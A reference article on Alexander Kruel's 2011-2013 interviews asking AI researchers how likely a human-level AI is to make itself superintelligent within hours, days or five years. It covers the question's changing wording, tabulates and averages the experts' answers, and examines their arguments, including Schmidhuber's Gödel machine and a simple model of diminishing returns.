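# Alexander Kruel's question on how fast human-level AI could become superintelligent

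## The interviews and the wording of the question

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the community blog LessWrong, began emailing researchers a short list of questions about risks from artificial intelligence. In one of them, referred to here as the takeoff question, he asked how likely it was that a human-level AI, once built, would modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, within days, or in less than five years. A human-level AI is a system about as able as people at some stated range of work. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. A fast takeoff lasts hours or days.

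The speed matters because it determines how long people would have to notice and correct a mistake in such a system. People who expect a fast takeoff usually base this on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. In 2011 the best-known advocates of that argument worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and many LessWrong readers shared their worry. Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, had donated to the institute a few times and thought its work was important, but the idea that a machine could improve itself far past human ability seemed speculative to him. He did not think he had the education to check it, so he asked people who might.

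### Collecting the answers

Kruel said he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI and how they saw those risks. In his email, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, he said that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and had no formal academic ties, and he asked for permission to publish the replies. In the comments on XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), one reader complained that experts had a dismal record of predicting AI, and another, jmmcd, answered that this was "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission". That seems right. The replies are decent evidence of what some researchers thought at the time, but much weaker evidence of how fast a takeoff would be.

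Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In June 2011 he posted his draft on LessWrong under the title *help writing marvin minsky* and asked for corrections. The draft cited a leading textbook on the chance that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, described the Singularity Institute's mission, and then invited Minsky to answer with all this in mind. One reader objected that the preamble would prime the estimates, and another found the list of references patronising for a man of Minsky's standing. Kruel cut both the preamble and the list, but Minsky never replied.

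After that, Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to people who were highly cited or well regarded, people with Wikipedia entries, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", people readers suggested, and people any of these linked to on their own sites. He also posted answers from a few people who asked to be included. He promised to publish every answer he had permission to publish, and he thought the open invitation to suggest names gave some protection against cherry-picking.

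AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, counted 37 interviewees in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), while LessWrong's list has 36 names. AI Impacts classified the 27 whose forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were detailed enough to use. Ten worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task, 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist, and three were none of these. The full list includes some people from well outside AI, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Fewer than 37 answered the takeoff question, since some skipped it and at least one, the AI researcher Alan Bundy, sent general remarks instead of answers. AI Impacts thought the series probably ended in 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dated it from 2011 to 2013.

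Kruel noted at the end of the Schmidhuber interview that most of the experts he had written to by mid-June 2011 had not responded, and that a few of those who had responded asked him not to publish their replies. With a later batch, he posted eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined or withheld permission. An employer's policy stopped one of them, and a roboticist did not want to play futurist. Another person supported eliciting probabilities but felt too ill-informed to go on record, though perhaps not too ill-informed to talk informally. One regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time.

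It is hard to tell which way this biases the published answers. Researchers who found the takeoff question silly had little reason to answer it, which would make the published set too favorable to fast takeoff. But researchers who privately thought fast takeoff fairly likely may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, which would have the opposite effect. Some of those who did answer also had a stake in the matter. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the Schmidhuber interview, recalled a survey at an AGI conference in which the forecasts clustered within the respondents' own careers, as though each thought that AI would either come from existing methods or take a very long time. Shulman was talking about dates, but the same bias could affect answers about takeoff.

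The replies were also not independent of one another. Kruel published the interviews as he went, and his email listed the people he had already interviewed. Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, said he had enjoyed reading the earlier responses. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, whose dismissive answers Kruel had already posted.

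### The parts of the question

The takeoff question specifies a starting point (human-level AI), a process (self-modification), an end point (vastly superhuman ability) and a time window. Changing any of these can greatly change a person's answer, even if their view of AI stays the same.

The requirement that the AI modify itself, meaning that it changes its own program or design, is the easiest part of the question to overlook. Improvements that human engineers make using the AI as a tool do not count, however quickly they come. Kruel also put his questions to LessWrong's readers in *Survey* (June 2011). One reader gave a probability of under 10% that an AI would modify itself to a superhuman level within a few years, but about 50% that it would help humans build superhuman AI within five. Somebody who read the question loosely would have reported the larger figure. An AI that builds a better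 successor, which in turn builds a better one, falls between these two cases. A reader later proposed adding a line to say that this counted as self-modification, but Kruel's final wording does not include one.

The end point is also vague, because Kruel didn't specify how much better "vastly" meant. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, had to assume a thousandfold gain in speed before he could give a probability. The three time windows are clearer. Anything that happens within hours also happens within days and within five years, so a consistent respondent's probabilities can't fall as the window lengthens. When a respondent gave only one number, as Rohrer did, it is unclear whether it applied to all three windows.

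Then there is the condition. Kruel was asking for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Write H for "human-level AI exists" and S for "it makes itself superintelligent within the window". The quantity he wanted was

P(S | H) = P(S and H) / P(H),

and the date at which H comes true is no part of it. A person can think human-level AI a century away and still expect a fast takeoff once it arrives.

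Two readers in the June survey show that a later date for human-level AI can go with a faster expected takeoff. One gave even odds of human-level AI by 2110 and a 90% chance of superintelligence within five years of its arrival. The other gave even odds by 2060 but only a 20% chance of superintelligence within the same window. Multiplying the first reader's numbers gives a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) that human-level AI arrives by 2110 and becomes superintelligent within five years. This assumes that the odds of a quick takeoff are the same whenever human-level AI arrives, which is doubtful because computing gets cheaper. J. Storrs Hall, an author on machine ethics, made his whole answer depend on the starting date for that reason.

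Kruel did not state the condition explicitly at first, which caused confusion. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, called the probability high "for the next few decades", which sounds more like a forecast for a particular period than a conditional probability. A reader of the survey asked, "probability of what exactly conditional on what exactly?" The reply, apparently Kruel's, restated the question as three formulas, one for each time window, with human-level AI "on supercomputer with Internet connection" as the condition.

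### How the wording changed

Kruel reworded the question at least five times. The versions ran roughly in this order:

| Version | Starting point | End point | Time window | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky draft and Schmidhuber interview, June 2011 | human-level or sub-human AI | "massive superhuman intelligence" | hours or days | none |
| Reader survey, June 2011 | "human level AGI" | the same | hours, days, under 5 years | supercomputer, Internet connection (added in a comment) |
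| First groups of experts | "human level AGI" | the same, but only "superhuman intelligence" in the note | the same | human-level speed, "100 GB Internet connection" |
| Variant sent to William Uther | professional competence at mathematics and programming | massively superhuman competence across domains | the same | none |
| January 2012 | professional competence at general reasoning | "vastly superhuman capabilities" | the same | none |
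| Final | the same, "or better, perhaps unevenly" | the same | the same | none |

The June 2011 wording was the harshest. It asked for a single probability covering both sub-human and human-level AI, and it allowed days at most for the AI to become superintelligent. A reader told Kruel that his scepticism was affecting how he worded the question. The usual scenario, this reader wrote, starts with an AI that is already superhuman, perhaps two or ten times as intelligent as a person, and takes weeks or months. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson, the line between a sudden takeoff and something less dramatic was most often two years. Kruel replied that he had not yet read that debate. He had inferred the scenario from what people said about Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who wanted to learn about intelligence by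 building a toddler-level AI. Goertzel had written that only people associated with the institute thought such a system might self-modify "its way up to massive superhuman intelligence", and Kruel's question used almost the same phrase. The first wording therefore came from an opponent's description of the claim, and a low answer to it counts little against the version that the institute's supporters held.

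Within days Kruel had dropped the sub-human AI from the question and added the window of under five years. The longer window allows for a different kind of takeoff, because five years might be enough to design and build new hardware, whereas in an afternoon an AI can do little more than rewrite its software and use whatever computers it can reach. Schmidhuber's interview came out two days after the reader survey but still had the old wording.

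For the first groups of experts, Kruel attached an explanatory note with formulas like those he had given the readers. The AI now ran "at human-level speed" instead of on a supercomputer, which removed the advantage that fast hardware would give it. But it had a "100 GB Internet connection", presumably meaning 100 gigabits per second, although GB measures an amount of data, not a rate. The formulas omitted both the word "massive" and self-modification. Taken literally, they would be satisfied by any superhuman intelligence that appeared in time, however it came about. A careful respondent could therefore have given a higher estimate for the formula than for the sentence above it.

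The sharpest criticism came after Kruel had published answers to this version. One reader, who judging from the other comments was Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, singled out the takeoff question as unlikely to get helpful responses and likely to make Kruel look uninformed. He suggested asking directly about one or a few of the factors the answer depends on. He worried more that the emails would leave researchers less open to serious arguments about AI risk. Shulman had similarly warned in June that a short message from a stranger was a poor introduction to the subject and might make people less receptive to fuller treatments later. Kruel answered that the Singularity Institute knew what his emails looked like and that he asked it for help with replies.

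Other readers criticized the phrase "human-level". One thought that researchers took it to mean the humanlike robot of science fiction and dismissed the idea. The suggested remedy was to name specific skills. A proposal to specify human-level competence at improving source code drew two objections: AI researchers did not think of this as a benchmark, and the level could be that of an average person, an average programmer or the best programmer alive.

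The version that Kruel sent to William Uther, an AI researcher, followed this advice in its starting point but went against it in its endpoint. The AI now began with professional competence in just mathematics and programming, but it had to reach "massive superhuman efficient cross-domain optimization competence", a phrase built on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence. It therefore had further to go than an AI with general human-level ability, since a system that can only prove theorems and write code would also have to learn everything else, including social skills.

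In January 2012 Kruel asked LessWrong for help with the questions again. That month's version starts from professional competence at general reasoning, "including science, mathematics, engineering and programming". It is the clearest version up to then, and one reader thought the answers had improved a good deal once the question no longer used "human-level" on its own. But the conditions about speed and Internet access were gone, so each respondent had to imagine the hardware. The wording also required an AI "roughly as good as humans" at four different things to match people on all of them at once. No real system is likely to do that, because it will be far ahead at some before it is adequate at others. A reader proposed adding "or better, perhaps unevenly", and Kruel agreed. The edit history of XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* shows the change. The new wording makes human ability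 the minimum for the starting point rather than a level the AI has to match. It also makes the jump shorter, since a system that meets the minimum everywhere may already be superhuman at, say, programming, the skill most useful for improving itself.

The argument over the wording continued after the questions were settled. An editor of LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* changed the introduction to call the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", saying Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that invited disdain. The next revision removed the insult. Kruel defended himself on LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* by saying he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times, which was clearly true. He also called the questions neutral, but that is harder to accept for the June 2011 version.

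Kruel published answers as they came in and reworded the question along the way, so his respondents answered different versions. Schmidhuber answered the version that mentioned only hours or days. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, answered the one with the note about human-level speed, and Hall answered the one about general reasoning.

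## What the experts answered

Most of the people who gave Kruel a clear verdict thought the jump to superintelligence was unlikely even within five years. A few thought it likely, and one called it nearly certain. The table groups the answers by verdict for 27 of the 36 people on XiXiDu's list of interviews. In the second column, "AGI" means the version of the question about a human-level AGI, which came with the note about Internet connections. "Reasoning" means the January 2012 version, which was about professional competence at general reasoning. Where an answer has three figures, they are for hours, days and under five years.

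| Respondent | Wording | Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | AGI | zero | sceptical |
| Monica Anderson, founder of an AI company | reasoning | 0.00% | sceptical |
| Peter Bentley, University College London | AGI | "It won't happen" | sceptical |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | AGI | 0.01% / 0.01% / 1% | sceptical |
| Michael Littman, reinforcement learning researcher | AGI | "epsilon" / "epsilon" / 1% | sceptical |
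| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | AGI | under 1% | sceptical |
| Eray Ozkural, computer scientist | reasoning | 10% within five years | sceptical |
| Pei Wang, AGI researcher | reasoning | not convinced that it is possible at all | sceptical |
| Peter Gacs, computer scientist | reasoning | a "sci-fi scenario" he did not believe in | sceptical |
| William Uther, AI researcher | AGI; also mathematics and programming | unlikely in every window; perhaps impossible | sceptical |
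| Laurent Orseau, AGI researcher | reasoning | fairly slow progress, no "sudden explosion" | sceptical |
| David Plaisted, University of North Carolina | AGI | "a far out possibility" | sceptical |
| John Tromp, computer scientist | reasoning | would take "plenty of real-life interaction" | sceptical |
| Kevin Korb, Monash University | reasoning | about 0% for an AI copied from brain recordings; otherwise hard to guess | conditional |
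| J. Storrs Hall, author on machine ethics | reasoning | out of reach in 1970, probably trivial in 2050 | conditional |
| Abram Demski, doctoral student in computer science | AGI | near zero in every window on fixed hardware; 1% / 5% / 90% with more processing power | conditional |
| Richard Carrier, historian | AGI | near 0 / near 0 / at least 33% for an AI built at once; at least 90% within days for one built in fifty years | conditional |
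| Paul Cohen, University of Arizona | reasoning | "quite sure", within "days, weeks or months" | high |
| Hector Levesque, AI researcher | AGI | "Good" | high |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford University | AGI | 5% / 50% / 90% | high |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | June 2011, hours or days only | "High for the next few decades" | high |
| Richard Loosemore, AGI researcher | reasoning | "near certainty" | high |
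| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | AGI | "We just don't know" | no verdict |
| Donald Loveland, researcher in automated theorem proving | AGI | unsure of the question; guessed "some years" for a first success | no verdict |
| Leo Pape, postdoc in Schmidhuber's group | AGI | did not know what "massive superhuman intelligence" was | no verdict |
| Michael Dyer, AI professor | reasoning | a dash | no verdict |
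| Alan Bundy, AI researcher | unclear | general remarks only | no verdict |

The table leaves out nine people. One is Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis and the subject of *Stan Franklin on risks from AI*. Gyrodiot lists the other eight, whose interviews Kruel did not cross-post to LessWrong: John Laird, Kristinn Thórisson, Randal Koene, Alexey Potapov, Larry Wasserman, Mark Changizi, Matt Mahoney and Timothy Gowers. Laird and Thórisson were apparently reassuring about AI in general. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from an Icelandic research institute, credits their interview with dispelling some common fears about computers that control everything. That view is compatible with almost any answer to the takeoff question.

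AI Impacts summarised two of Kruel's other questions but not this one, so the counts and averages below are this reference's own calculations. For a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, AI Impacts reported median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070, based on the 20 people who gave all three dates. It also judged that most respondents found human extinction from AI implausible.

### Counting the verdicts

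Any count depends on how one classifies the vaguer replies. Here, a reply counts as sceptical if the expert gave a probability of 10% or less for the longest window Kruel offered, or rejected the scenario or played down its chances in words. It counts as high if the expert thought the jump more likely than not within that window, and as conditional if the answer depended on something Kruel left open, such as the date or the hardware. All other replies count as giving no verdict.

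By this rule, 13 of the 27 replies are sceptical, 5 are high, 4 are conditional and 5 have no verdict. Of the 18 experts who gave an unconditional verdict, 13 were sceptical.

Some of these decisions were close. Cohen was confident that a machine that could read and understand what it read would soon become "vastly more generative than humans". He called human-level general reasoning "our greatest challenge" and thought it well out of reach, but Kruel's question takes that step as given. He did not say that the machine would improve by modifying itself, so one could argue that he was answering a slightly easier question. Loosemore also attached a condition, that nobody had built the AI with "dumb techniques". Elsewhere in the interview, though, he said that people who used the techniques he objected to would never get a generally intelligent machine. If so, any human-level AI would meet his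 condition, and his answer is simply high.

Tromp's reply is the hardest of the sceptical ones to classify. A need for plenty of real-life interaction would rule out reaching superintelligence within hours and probably within days, but perhaps not within five years. Plaisted wrote that the idea seemed far out "right now", which may refer to the technology of 2011 rather than to what a human-level AI could do. Orseau expected slow progress but gave no date, and added that people might need to prepare for a faster takeoff just in case. Moving all three to "no verdict" would leave 10 sceptical answers and 5 high ones.

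High answers would be in the majority only if all nine people missing from the table had given one, which seems very unlikely, and even then the count would be 14 to 13. The four conditional replies alone could not reverse the order either, since counting them all as high would still leave that side behind, 13 to 9.

Where the anonymous replies touch on the question, they lean the same way as the named ones. One researcher did not think human-level AI would immediately lead to superhuman AI, or that such a machine would probably be much more successful than people at making itself smarter. Another, whom Kruel paraphrased in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, thought the singularity unlikely "in the foreseeable future", although this may be as much a forecast of when it would happen as of how fast. In the comments there, Kruel also put his questions to a reader who belonged to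 a group he was already emailing. This reader gave 0.01% for hours, 0.1% for days and 3% for the longest window. The same reader had donated a small amount to the Singularity Institute, so a low estimate did not always go with a low opinion of the people worried about AI.

### Averaging the numbers

Ten of the 27 experts gave a figure that applies to the five-year window. Seven of those figures were unconditional, assuming that Rohrer's single answer and the zeros from Hayes and Anderson cover all three windows. The seven are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 10 and 90%, if Rohrer's "under 1%" is counted as 1%. Their median is 1% and their mean is about 15%. Without Nilsson's 90%, the mean falls to about 2%.

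The other three are Korb, Demski and Carrier. Korb gave a figure only for an AI copied from brain recordings and would not guess at any other kind, so the averages here leave him out. Demski and Carrier are harder to include because each gave both a low and a high figure. Demski's were near zero and 90%. Carrier's low figure was 33%, his minimum for an AI built straight away by a funded project. His high figure was for an AI built in fifty years. He did not give a five-year figure for that case, but it must be at least the 90% he gave for within days.

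| Answers included | Five-year figures, in % | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven unconditional answers | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 90 | 1% | 15% |
| With Demski's and Carrier's low figures | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 33, 90 | 1% | 15% |
| With Demski's and Carrier's high figures | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 1% | 31% |

The mean doubles, but the median does not change. Both men's other answers suggest that the higher figures are closer to what they believed. When Demski estimated the risk of extinction, he gave a 90% chance that a human-level AI would work out how to use spare computing power on the Internet. Combining that with his takeoff figures gives 0.9 × 90%, or about 81%, for the five-year window. But he said that self-modification would not help with a shortage of processing power, so his answer to Kruel's question, read literally, is still near zero.

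Carrier gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. He therefore thought it would probably arrive decades after the immediate start that his 33% figure assumed. If his five-year figure rises in a straight line from 33% in 2012 to 90% fifty years later, weighting it by his dates gives roughly two thirds. The straight line is a guess, but any steady rise would make the weighted figure well above 33%.

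These averages are poor estimates of expert opinion. Of the seven experts who answered unconditionally, six gave a takeoff within five years little or no chance and one expected it, with no answers between 10% and 90%. The mean of 15% is therefore especially misleading, because it suggests a group who thought such a takeoff possible but unlikely.

The median for the five-year window leaves out four of the five people with high answers, Schmidhuber, Loosemore, Levesque and Cohen, because they answered in words. Six of the 13 sceptics gave a number, so the numerical answers look more sceptical than the group as a whole. The typical respondent was still a sceptic, since 13 of the 22 people with some kind of verdict were on the sceptical side even if all four conditional replies count as high. But we can't tell whether the median would have been 1%, 5% or 0.01% if everyone had given a number,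 because seven of the sceptics never did.

The estimates also did not all measure the same thing. Ozkural's 10% was for a thousandfold gain in speed, which was his definition of "vastly". He thought that ordinary progress in hardware, if it continued, would make the AI 20 or 30 times faster than a person within five years, so a less demanding definition would have raised his estimate, perhaps by a lot. Anderson's 0.00% puzzled one reader, who would not have given even young-earth creationism so low a probability. Another reader suggested that Anderson had rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, in which case her estimate could have been anything below 0.005%. With so few answers, one person's choice of definition can move the mean by several percentage points.

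### Hours, days and years

Respondents agreed much more about the chance of a takeoff within hours than within years. Nobody gave a figure above 5% for hours except Carrier, who said the chance would exceed 90% with technology such as people might have in 2500. Nilsson gave 5%, and Demski gave 1%, assuming extra processing power. Any support for a takeoff within hours came from respondents who answered in words rather than numbers. Loosemore's "near certainty" did not distinguish between the time windows, and Schmidhuber answered a version of the question that combined hours and days.

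Some experts gave much higher probabilities for the longer window. Finin's estimate rose from 0.01% for days to 1% for five years. Demski's rose from 5% to 90% on the assumption of more hardware. Nilsson's three figures imply a 5% chance that the jump takes hours, a 45% chance that it takes days, a 40% chance that it takes longer but under five years, and a 10% chance that it takes longer still or never happens. It would be wrong to cite Nilsson as giving 90% to a fast takeoff, because that figure includes jumps that take years. He gave 50% to a takeoff lasting hours or days, which is still far above anyone else's unconditional figure.

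Respondents' dates for human-level AI were a poor guide to their answers on takeoff. Loosemore gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2020, and Anderson gave even odds for 2026, so both were among the more optimistic respondents. But on the takeoff question, one gave a probability near 100% and the other gave 0.00%.

### Nilsson's 90% and 0.01%

Nilsson thought superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI within five years. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, but put the chance of human extinction from badly done AI at 0.01% for the whole century. A LessWrong reader found these answers hard to reconcile.

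His figures do not contradict each other. Multiplying them gives about an 80% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that human-level AI arrives by 2100 and becomes superhuman within five years. If his 0.01% was the overall chance of extinction from AI this century, he must have thought that superhuman AI would cause it in at most about one in 8,000 cases. If he took Kruel's condition literally, and the 0.01% already assumed a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, the figure is one in 10,000. Either way, he thought superhuman AI was likely to arrive and very unlikely to cause extinction. Many LessWrong readers would have strongly disagreed that extinction was so unlikely.

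The most likely explanation is that Nilsson had a less capable kind of machine in mind. He measured AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do, which he called the employment test. He defined human-level AI as doing around 80% of jobs at least as well as people, and said he would use the same test for superhuman intelligence, without giving a new percentage. One reader pointed out that this is a more limited achievement than general intelligence. If research aims to automate production, the reader argued, the result could be a system whose goal is to fill orders for paperclips rather than make as many as possible. The reader who had raised the puzzle thought Nilsson might doubt that superintelligence would make an AI very powerful.

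The test is also loosely defined. A reader noted that existing computers might already pass if holding a door open counts as a job. The result also depends on whether one counts kinds of job or numbers of workers, and the number of workers in a job would change as machines took it over. Going from 80% of jobs to nearly all of them in five years would be an enormous economic change, but it is a much smaller step than going from human ability to the "massive superhuman intelligence" in Kruel's question. Nilsson's 90% is therefore weaker support for Kruel's scenario than it first appears, and it is the only high estimate given without conditions.

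Nilsson may also have expected people to take precautions. He wanted spending on safe AI to rise from "little more" than the current level to "much" and then "vastly" more as AGI came closer. Expecting precautions would help explain a low estimate of the overall risk, but not of the risk from badly done AI, since that condition assumes nobody had proved the system safe.

Carrier also separated speed from danger. He gave high odds of a quick takeoff for an AI built later in the century, but put the chance of AI wiping people out against their will at practically nothing. He thought people were far more likely to eventually choose to become machines themselves. Legg, by contrast, would not commit himself on how fast a human-level AI could improve, or whether it could improve much at all, but he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

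## The reasons behind the answers, and how they have held up

Several people gave Kruel numbers without reasons. Finin wrote only the figures, Rohrer called his replies "wild-ass guesses", and Nilsson warned that his might be hasty. Those who gave reasons mostly argued about whether a machine could make itself smarter by rewriting its program, how much copying and faster hardware would add, how long experiments would delay progress, and whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find.

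### Rewriting its own program

Hayes thought the process could not begin. He wrote that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, and that a learning program is still the same program after it has learned. People who learn become "more informed, but not more intelligent", and he expected the same of machines.

Later AI has made this harder to maintain. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, runs the same code before and after training. Training changes only the numbers stored in the network, yet it can take the network from producing gibberish to writing software. Even if the trained network is merely better informed, that isn't much of a limit on what it can do. Demski also separated knowledge from processing power, but he drew a milder conclusion than Hayes. He thought the system would keep gaining knowledge, which might make it superhuman within five years,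 but not massively so, because it would run short of processing power.

Uther based his argument on what people have achieved. "I've had an internet connection for years and I'm not super-human yet," he wrote. He also asked why research labs, if they are smarter than individuals, had not built ever smarter labs until they were far ahead of everyone else. He meant this as a puzzle and allowed that it might already be happening. The anonymous researcher who doubted that a human-level AI would be much better than people at improving itself argued similarly that many human-level minds had worked on AI for a long time without producing even one artificial human.

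Part of this argument no longer holds, since human researchers have built machines that match or beat people at a great deal of intellectual work. But it took a large field several decades, which is a good reason to doubt a takeoff within hours and a weaker reason to doubt one within five years. Also, unlike software, people cannot copy themselves, or change part of their brain, test the result and undo it. If these limits, rather than a lack of intelligence, have kept people from becoming superhuman, their failure is poor evidence about software.

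Korb thought the answer depended on how people had built the AI. If they had copied it from detailed recordings of a brain, they might not understand why it worked, and he put the chance of a takeoff at about zero. If they had built it through breakthroughs in design, he expected the singularity to follow. Current models fall in between, because engineers understand the training procedure far better than the trained network. Such an AI could more easily improve the training procedure for its successor than edit itself, but training a leading model takes weeks or months.

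Orseau compared the problem to improving an emulated human brain. He argued that if there were an easy way to modify the software, natural selection would probably have found it. Anderson was even more sceptical about takeoff, but one of her views suggests a possible reply. She thought human intelligence stopped increasing because it was already good enough for survival. If so, there may be easy improvements that evolution never made, particularly any that would have required too much food.

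### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's high answer rested partly on the Gödel machine, a design he had published in 2003 for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The program contains a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs in a formal system. The program makes a change only once the searcher has proved that the change raises its expected reward, given its limited computing power. It can rewrite the searcher too, so it might become quicker at finding further improvements.

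In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he backed this up with a theorem about speed. Before its first rewrite, a Gödel machine can run HSEARCH, an algorithm by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. HSEARCH looks for programs that provably solve a given problem and spends most of its time running the one with the best proven time limit. Let t(x) be the time that the fastest provably correct program needs for an input x. HSEARCH then needs at most about

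(1 + ε) × t(x) + c,

where ε can be any number above zero, however small, and c is the same for every input. As the inputs get larger and t(x) grows, c becomes a negligible share of the total. This is what it means to call the method asymptotically optimal.

The problem is that the constant c is very large, because it includes the time needed to find the right program and its proof by brute force. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of plain text. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^283 seconds to check them all, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A proof about a useful program would probably be much longer than 125 characters. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the constant matters for many real-world problems, which he described as "small and simple", but practically every problem that anyone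 needs to solve is small in this sense.

A Gödel machine could in principle replace its slow searcher with a faster method by proving that the switch was an improvement. But it would have to find that first proof with the slow searcher, and some useful rewrites may have no proof in its formal system. The theorem puts no practical limit on how long the search could take, so it gives no reason to expect a takeoff within days or within five years. Schmidhuber hoped that the theory would soon lead to practical general problem solvers running at a few trillion instructions per second. Progress since then has mostly come from trial and error, with engineers changing how they train a network and keeping the changes that improve the results.

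### Copies, speed and quick learning

Loosemore expected better-than-human AI immediately after human-level AI, because engineers could at least run the relevant parts of it faster. Hall suggested making 20,000 copies and organizing them like Google or Apple. He wrote that the difficulty "is economic, not technical". Plaisted objected that the AI would need robots able to build or modify hardware, but that objection applies only once the AI has used up existing computers.

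Under Hall's suggestion, 20,000 copies could do as much work in a day as one person does in 80 years of 250 working days. That is not the same as 80 years of progress, because some work has to happen in order. Uther gave the example of social skills, which a machine can learn only by interacting with people. It could gather a lot of data by talking to everyone on Earth at once, but he thought that some parts of learning about a system could not be done in parallel.

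Cohen and Levesque based their answers on how fast a machine could learn instead. Levesque thought a human-level machine ought to learn what people know more quickly than people do, and Cohen expected anything that could read with understanding to far surpass people within months at most. Language models have since partly tested this idea. They were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and for several years they could discuss almost any of it but were not vastly better than people at producing new ideas. Cohen could reply that they did not really understand what they read. Still, the gap between broad knowledge and original work lasted longer than his answer suggests it would.

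### Waiting for experiments

Littman did not believe that introspection, even superhuman introspection, could greatly boost intelligence, because a mind has to try things in the world to learn what works. Tromp similarly thought an AI would need real-life interaction. Asked separately how much harder it would be to build an AI substantially better than people, Tromp guessed a decade or two, and Gacs said 30 years. Anderson thought programming was 1% about programming and 99% about understanding the reality a program has to deal with, and that a machine could only learn about that reality slowly.

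Hall agreed about science, even though he thought a takeoff would probably be trivial by 2050. He wrote that much of research is experiment and data gathering, and that resources limit these more than intelligence does; even a brilliant AI would have to wait for cells to grow.

The argument is weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. An AI improving only its own software might not need a laboratory, but it would need computing power, and the most informative experiments are often the largest. Whether this slows a takeoff depends on how much research the AI can do with a fixed supply of chips and how much each piece of research improves its abilities.

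### Diminishing returns in numbers

Legg worried that even theoretically optimal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. Ozkural said more precisely that an exponential increase in speed might bring only a linear increase in intelligence. For example, a machine might solve problems by trying every possible program in order of length. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try, so making the machine a thousand times faster lets it search programs only about ten bits longer. Ozkural told readers to treat the claim with caution, and it applies much better to blind search than to a system that learns where to look.

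He also described the opposite possibility, an "infinity point" that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had proposed in 1985. AI would help computers improve faster, which would make the AI smarter, until in theory its intelligence became infinite after a finite time. Physical limits would eventually stop this, as Ozkural noted, but perhaps only far above human ability.

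A simple model covers both of these cases. Let A be the AI's ability and R the research accumulated so far, with

A = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times ability doubles when accumulated research doubles once. If the AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its ability, A, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply ability by 1,024, about the thousandfold gain that Ozkural took "vastly" to mean.

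| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes three months | First doubling needed for ten in five years | First doubling needed for ten in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 10 months | 18 months | about 7 hours |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years | 6 months | 2.4 hours |
| 0.5 | twice | 256 years | under 2 days | 84 seconds |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, the end of which is Solomonoff's infinity point. If the first doubling takes three months, that point comes after a little over 10 months at r = 2. With the same first doubling at r = 0.5, ability grows only linearly, reaching 21 times its starting level after five years.

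The value of r matters much less for Kruel's shorter windows. However high it is, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before, so the first can take up at most about half of the total time. For ten doublings to fit within a day, the first must therefore happen within about 12 hours. Somebody who expects a takeoff in hours has to explain how a system only about as good as its makers could double its ability that quickly. A takeoff in under five years doesn't require such a fast first doubling.

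In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past data that if AI took over AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress significantly. In the model above, r could then be greater than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reported some evidence of increasing returns but described it as highly uncertain, because the data were weak and the models misspecified. These problems are serious because estimating r requires measuring both ability and accumulated research, and neither has natural units. Researchers and computing power have also grown together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the gains.

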